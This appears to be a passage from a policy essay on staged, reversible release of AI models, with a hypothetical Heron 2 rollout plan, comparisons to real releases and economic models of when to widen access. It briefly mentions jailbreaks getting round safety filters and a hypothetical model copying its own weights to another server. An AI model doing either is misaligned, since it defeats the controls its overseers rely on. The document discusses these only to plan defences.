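| From 2 to 3 | Outside testers find no way to unlock a whole class of dangerous answers | Somebody who is not on a partner's list gets in |
| From 3 to 4 | Filters stop 95% of planted dangerous requests and block no more than 0.5% of harmless ones | A jailbreak gives users a dangerous ability that Heron 1 and rival models lack |
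| From 4 to 5 | Each cloud company closes a test version in every region within four hours | A company misses a region or the deadline |
| From 5 to 6 | With its safeguards stripped out, Heron 2 adds no dangerous ability to what open models already offer | Nothing can bring the copies back |

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak on a Friday evening, when Heron 2 is at stage 4. Staff first run the same prompts on Heron 1 and two rival models. If those models give equally useful answers, the developer repairs the filter and leaves stage 4 open. If only Heron 2 gives answers that useful, the developer moves the 20 million app users to Heron 1 that night. The 2,000 companies keep access because the developer knows who they are and can search their recent requests for the same jailbreak. If the search finds it, the developer closes stage 3 too.

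A developer cannot tell by comparing the models whether a narrow jailbreak will lead to a broader one, so it should be willing to close a stage for a weekend on suspicion alone, especially when the fallback is good.

Withdrawing access works differently if the danger comes from the model rather than its users. If Heron 2 were caught copying its own weights to another server, the developer should close every stage at once, including internal use.

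The last row of the plan may never apply. If Heron 2 without its safeguards is much better at hacking than any open model, the release stops at stage 5.

### How real releases compare

OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that writes text, made staged release well known. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it studied misuse and shared the larger versions with a few research partners. OpenAI could cancel a planned release, but it could not recall a version that people had already downloaded. The delay was also becoming less useful, because by August two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica of the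 largest version. This did not matter, mainly because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

Mythos Preview was much easier to take back. Anthropic released it in April 2026 to about 50 organisations that build or protect important software, and said it did not plan to make that model generally available. It planned to test its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. This is a good idea that other developers could copy, because it introduces the safeguards in stages as well as the model. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet security requirements.

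The model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, and Anthropic could decide on access one organisation at a time. Techzine reported that some participants kept access to Mythos Preview during the June suspension, while the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, learned that its earlier invitation no longer held. But Anthropic's April announcement gave a condition only for widening access to models of this class, and it did not list any event that would end a partner's access.

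Anthropic divided access to the next release by skill as well as by user. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different filters, and a planned third version would have let selected biologists work without the biology filter while keeping the hacking filter. This design is the most reversible in any of these releases because a developer can restore one filter for one group and leave everything else alone. On Fable 5's launch day, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of its sessions never triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, so the restriction affected few people's work.

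The release widened access too much in one step. Selected customers had tried Fable 5 early, but on 9 June Anthropic released it to all its customers and the cloud platforms at once, with no equivalent of stage 3. When the government's order came three days later, there was no smaller public group to fall back to.

Two weeks after that order, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for the limit, and the company used the preview partly to learn whether its safeguards let honest users finish normal work. This was worth testing, and OpenAI could have closed the preview at any time because it hosted the model. But it was already promising general access "in the coming weeks" and published no result that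 would have prevented it. The wider release followed in July, so the preview was mostly a delay, though the company did learn something from it.

A hosted period before open release can also mislead if the hosted model differs from the one released. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which opened its chatbot Grok to a limited group in late 2023 and published the weights of the underlying model, Grok-1, in March 2024. The published weights were an early version that xAI had not yet trained for conversation, so months of observing how people used the chatbot could reveal little about how they would use that version. Moonshot's 11-day hosted period for Kimi K3 had a related flaw, because announcing a publication date leaves little room to change the plan after a bad result.

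### Objections to staging

Gated access favours the well connected. Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft were among Glasswing's first partners, while a small security firm that competes with one of them got no access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need such tools, but it had let in only about 200 by June. The choice of partners was still defensible, because they maintain widely used software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in it within weeks.

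That argument supports a short head start better than a lasting privilege. Once the most urgent repairs are under way, the developer should publish its criteria, let anyone apply, and explain any refusals. Anthropic moved in this direction in October when it opened Defense Access to independent researchers and set a target of deciding on applications within two days. When there are more qualified applicants than places, a lottery would be fairer than an account manager's judgment.

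*MAIAM* would have regulators run the access tiers. This would stop developers from favouring customers for commercial reasons, but regulators may favour some for political reasons. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that companies could capture such a process, so that only a few models are approved. Regulators are better placed to set the criteria and hear appeals than to choose the customers.

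Revocable access also gives the vendor power over its customers. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its program at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak accounts because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told the people affected to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries after the June shutdown. Customers that run their own copy of a model avoid these problems, as Solaiman and colleagues point out.

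Contracts can limit the developer's power to withdraw a model. They can list the grounds for withdrawal, require written reasons within a day or two, guarantee the fallback model at the old price, and let an outsider decide appeals. They should not make the developer wait for the appeal before acting, or the stage stops being reversible. Some customers, such as a foreign government's cyber agency, will reasonably find this insufficient. The developer could give them the weights of an older model that has already proved safe enough to lose control of. These customers would then have a model that nobody else can switch off, and the developer could still withdraw the newest one.

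Competition is probably the objection developers feel most. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A developer that spends those months on stages 2 and 3 gives up sales. The delay may also leave defenders without a tool that attackers will soon have, which is one reason OpenAI does not want the government preview to become routine.

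Reversible stages reduce what a developer loses by waiting, because a developer that can withdraw access doesn't need to be as certain before expanding it. It can also sell access to most of a model's abilities immediately and hold back only the dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These measures don't help with publishing weights, where a developer that waits may permanently lose users to one that doesn't.

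The last objection is that a stage nobody has ever reversed will not be reversed when it matters. Access that people are used to is hard to take away, even for routine reasons. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscribers' ordinary allowance on 23 June because it expected a shortage of capacity. After the suspension it set a new date of 7 July, then moved it to 12 July after some users complained. A clearer example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored within days of removing it.

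Developers do reverse small stages of access, as OpenAI did with the faulty Daybreak approvals, but those cases involved few people and little money. The only complete withdrawal of a leading model from the public in 2026 happened because a government ordered it, so it is weak evidence that a company would withdraw one voluntarily.

Practice can make a reversal less disruptive. Before each move forward, the developer of Heron 2 could close the current stage for an hour, with notice to critical users, and let everyone see the fallback work. Customers would then build products that keep working during a closure. Practice does not show that managers would accept a month of lost revenue, so the authority to close a stage should belong to someone whose pay does not depend on sales. Renewing a stage should also require that person's signature. If the signature is missing on the day the stage expires,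 the servers would stop issuing keys and Heron 1 would take over.

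## How long to stay at a reversible stage

The plan for Heron 2 sets out what the developer must find before each step, but not how long to look. Every month at a small stage delays the benefits of a good model, while moving on too soon can make the release of a bad one permanent. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first in decisions about forests and roads.

### The value of keeping a choice open

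Suppose a government can build a road through a forest now, or decide in ten years, when biologists will know more about what lives there. If it waits, it can still build the road if the forest turns out to be ordinary, but once it builds, it cannot restore the forest, even if biologists later find that it was precious. Comparing the average benefits of the road and the forest ignores this difference and makes building now look better than it is.

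Arrow and Fisher made this argument about developing natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry made it about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

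Economists call the extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the value of waiting when decision-makers will use new information, minus the value of waiting when they will not. It is never negative, but it can be too small to matter. They quote the 1974 paper's warning that irreversibility "does not mean that" an action "should not be undertaken".

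Waiting has this value only if new information will arrive. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Bernanke's (1980) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives a corresponding rule for business investment, that a company should go ahead with a project only when postponing it would cost more than the expected value of what the company would learn by waiting. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for waiting can also fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

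### An example with two periods

The numbers in this example are invented. A model in full use yields 10 units of benefit a period. With probability 0.1, it has a hidden danger that causes 100 units of harm a period, for a net loss of 90. The expected net benefit of full use is 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 a period. Releasing the model to a tenth of the users divides both the benefit and the harm by ten, so the expected net benefit in period one is zero whatever the size of the release. The developer's plans therefore differ in expected net benefit only in period two.

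Under one plan, the developer releases the model to everyone at once, and full use reveals any danger for certain by the end of period one. The developer then withdraws the share $w$ of the model's use that a halt can end. With probability 0.9 the model is safe and earns 10 in period two. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous, and the share $1-w$ that nobody can withdraw keeps losing money at the full rate of 90. The plan is worth

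$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 90\,(1-w)=9-9(1-w)=9w$$

Under the other plan, the developer starts with a small stage that it can withdraw completely. If the model is dangerous, this stage reveals the danger with probability $d$, and the developer closes it and earns nothing in period two. If the stage reveals nothing, the developer releases the model to everyone, and a danger that the stage missed costs 90. This plan is worth

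$$0.9\times 10-0.1\,(1-d)\times 90=9-9(1-d)=9d$$

The small stage is the better plan when $d$ is larger than $w$. The table shows this comparison for models that are easier or harder to withdraw.

| Model | Share a halt can withdraw | Worth of releasing to everyone at once | The small stage is better if it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | 98% | 8.8 | Over 98% of dangers |
| Mostly hosted, with some published copies | 90% | 8.1 | Over 90% |
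| The same, if requests to the copies are 20 times as dangerous | 31% | 2.8 | Over 31% |
| Published, and nearly all use is on private machines | 5% | 0.5 | Over 5% |

The 90% and 31% come from the inventory example. The lower figure is the one to use here, because the example measures harm.

Being able to withdraw a model partly substitutes for detecting its problems early. A developer that can withdraw a model almost completely gains little from a long search for problems before full release, since it can still act on those that appear in full use. Giving up the ability to withdraw matters less if the developer's tests are very sensitive. Spending on faster withdrawal therefore buys some of the same protection as spending on better testing.

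A small stage has no value if developers learn nothing from it, however long it lasts. OpenAI's small trial of the overly flattering GPT-4o measured users' approval, so it had almost no chance of revealing the flattery. Similarly, the 11 days in which Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 had almost no chance of revealing any misuse that requires removing the safeguards.

A model that will be published needs the most evidence before release. When $w$ is near zero, releasing it immediately is worth almost nothing in this example, and even a stage that catches one danger in ten improves on immediate release.

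If the model is dangerous, a full release loses 90 units in the example's first period, while a stage with 1% of the users loses 0.9. Many regulators would care about this difference. Someone who wants to avoid disasters, and not just do well on average, should choose the small stage even when $d$ is somewhat below $w$.

The result also depends on the probability of danger. At 15%, a full release loses 5 units in period one on average, and the small stage is better than a fully reversible release once it catches about 63% of dangers. At 5%, a full release earns an average of 5 units in period one. Over two periods, publishing the model at once is worth 10, while a small stage that catches every danger is worth 9.5. The small stage becomes more favorable the longer published copies stay in use, and over three periods it is worth 19, compared with 15 for publishing at once.

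### When to move on

The same reasoning gives a rule for leaving a stage. Suppose a newer model will replace this one in 24 months, so each month at the small stage costs 10 units of benefit if the model is safe. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would do 2,160 units of net harm, which is 24 months at 90. Let $p$ be the current probability that the model is dangerous, $H$ the harm, $b$ the monthly benefit, and $d$ the chance that one month at the stage reveals a danger. Another month is worth it as long as

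$$p\,d\,H>(1-p)\,b$$

The left side is the expected harm prevented by another month of looking, and the right side is the expected benefit lost. Each month without a finding lowers the probability of danger by multiplying the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $1-d$. Eventually the left side falls below the right, and the developer should stop waiting. The table starts from a 10% probability of danger.

| Chance of finding a danger each month | Months to stay | Probability of danger on leaving | Worth of the whole plan |
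|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 0.7% | 175 |
| 30% | 6 | 1.3% | 137 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.1% | 51 |
| 5% | 4 | 8.3% | 4 |
| 2% | 0 | 10% | 0 |

A less sensitive stage has to last longer, but below a certain sensitivity the developer should not spend even a month there. Skipping the stage does not by itself justify publishing the model. In the last row, publication has an expected value of exactly zero. If the probability of danger were slightly higher, the expected value would be negative, and the developer should find a better test or keep the model hosted.

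The rule gives a different result for a hosted model. If the developer would find the fault within a month of full release and withdraw the model, $H$ is only 90, and none of the stages in the table is worth a month's delay. For ordinary faults, a developer can therefore move through the hosted stages quickly. For a model whose answer to a single question might help somebody build a weapon, $H$ is very large even if the developer can shut the model down within minutes.

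The table optimistically assumes the same chance of a finding every month. Testers usually find the easy faults first, so six months without a finding are weaker evidence than the calculation implies. A developer can partly correct for this by changing who has access or what the testers try.

### Harms that only wide use reveals

Some harms are too rare to appear in a small stage. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, a stage with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including a case. The chance rises to 63% with 100,000 users and 95% with 300,000. Other harms emerge only when most people use a model. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

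Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model around this problem. If AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds out in period one equals the share of possible users who adopt it. If half adopt it, the chance is 50%. Let $D$ be the cost of the danger per period and $\delta$ the weight that the regulator gives to period two. When adoption is reversible, the algebra leads to full release in period one whenever

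$$p\le\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{D+\delta b}$$

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its derivation.) With the numbers from the earlier example and equal weight on both periods, the limit is about 18%. Full release loses money on average in period one if the probability of danger is above 10%. Between 10% and 18%, the regulator should accept that loss because of what it will learn from the release.

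When adoption is irreversible, the regulator has to weigh the value of learning from a release against the harm it cannot undo. In the same example, releasing to a share $x$ of users gains $9x$ from learning and loses $9x^2$ because those users cannot go back. The net gain, $9x(1-x)$, peaks at 2.25 when half the users get the model. A fully reversible small stage does better if it catches more than a quarter of dangers.

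The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best speed of adoption in Gans's model. An optimistic regulator is one who would release the AI model on current evidence.

| Source of learning | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

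The case for speed is strongest for hosted models. A developer that keeps the weights can give a model to millions of people, learn what only wide use reveals, and still withdraw it. The half-release has no equivalent for published weights, because a developer cannot publish them to only half the world. It can publish them to everyone or to no one, and in this example both options are worth zero.

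### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, after which some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is. A sector should adopt the technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year times the chance of being unable to switch back times the loss that would follow.

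In one numerical example, the initial probability of an eventual disaster is 20%, its expected arrival time is 20 years, and half the adopting sectors would be stuck with the technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one grows by 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years.

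In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less and avoiding a disaster matters more. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds a related effect for companies buying AI, where expecting much better models next year can make it less attractive to commit fully to this year's. It also finds that a company that learns a great deal from full use may do better not to wait.

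These long periods come mostly from the assumption that a disaster, if one is coming, would take decades to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one in the example has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster would typically appear within one year, three quiet years would reduce the probability to about 1%. The two technologies also start out equally productive, so there is little to gain from switching early. Under the paper's formula, even the least harmful sector should wait about 18 years at the lower growth rate. These figures are not a timetable for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman call for caution in interpreting their conclusions.

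Their argument about companies is more robust. A company that bears only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early, and the sectors where it could do the most harm may not be the last to adopt it. If taxing each sector separately is impractical, they suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while keeping the technology out of high-risk ones until it has a longer record. A regulator could do the same with an AI model by allowing it in customer service before medicine.

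### What the disagreement depends on

Gans assumes that people learn about harm by using AI, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, however many use it. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something, but leave experiments in a few sectors to later research. Fisher and Hanemann discussed the same distinction in 1985. They agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development can provide the information, as when an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. But they thought that research could answer most questions about environmental damage without any development, and that it matters how much development the information requires.

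For AI, how long to stay at a reversible stage depends on the danger. Specialists can test whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers without releasing it to the public. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, and they could have done so just as easily in a restricted trial. Effects on schools, jobs or lonely people take longer to appear and need many users. Before publishing any weights, a developer should test for weapons and hacking risks at a small stage and look for these slower effects during wide hosted use.

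In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning that comes both from using a technology and from the passage of time. The company in their model may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public does. They prove that the regulator best protects against the worst case by limiting how far the company can expand in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the limit allows, and when it does so because of private doubts, its caution also protects the public.

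They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models was premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Their point about learning still holds, but the years without significant harm were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

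### Delay and rivals

Waiting also deprives people of the benefits of a good model, which for a medical or security tool may include saved lives. The formulas account for this loss only if somebody estimates $b$ honestly. Regulators tend to hear more about harms than about delayed benefits, so they may set $b$ too low, while developers have an incentive to set it too high.

Rivals further reduce the value of waiting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another company will publish an equally dangerous model in period two whatever the first developer does. Discovering the danger then prevents half as much harm on average, and the small stage's advantage over publishing at once falls from $9d$ to $4.5d$. If the developer finds the danger during the small stage, it can recover some of the difference by warning rivals and defenders.

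Time spent at a reversible stage also has to be productive. Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, studies the development of models before release in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the scenario, a laboratory must cut the monthly risk of catastrophe about 57-fold to stay under a regulator's limit. With all its computing power on safety research, the laboratory can halve the risk every 2.9 months, so compliance takes at least 17 months. The regulator also allows no more than a year's delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule could satisfy both limits. The scenario relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

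A regulator could limit how fast a hosted model spreads by capping how many users it may gain each month and raising the cap as the evidence improves. Publishing the weights would need a separate decision, because access to them would go from a few people to everyone in a single day.
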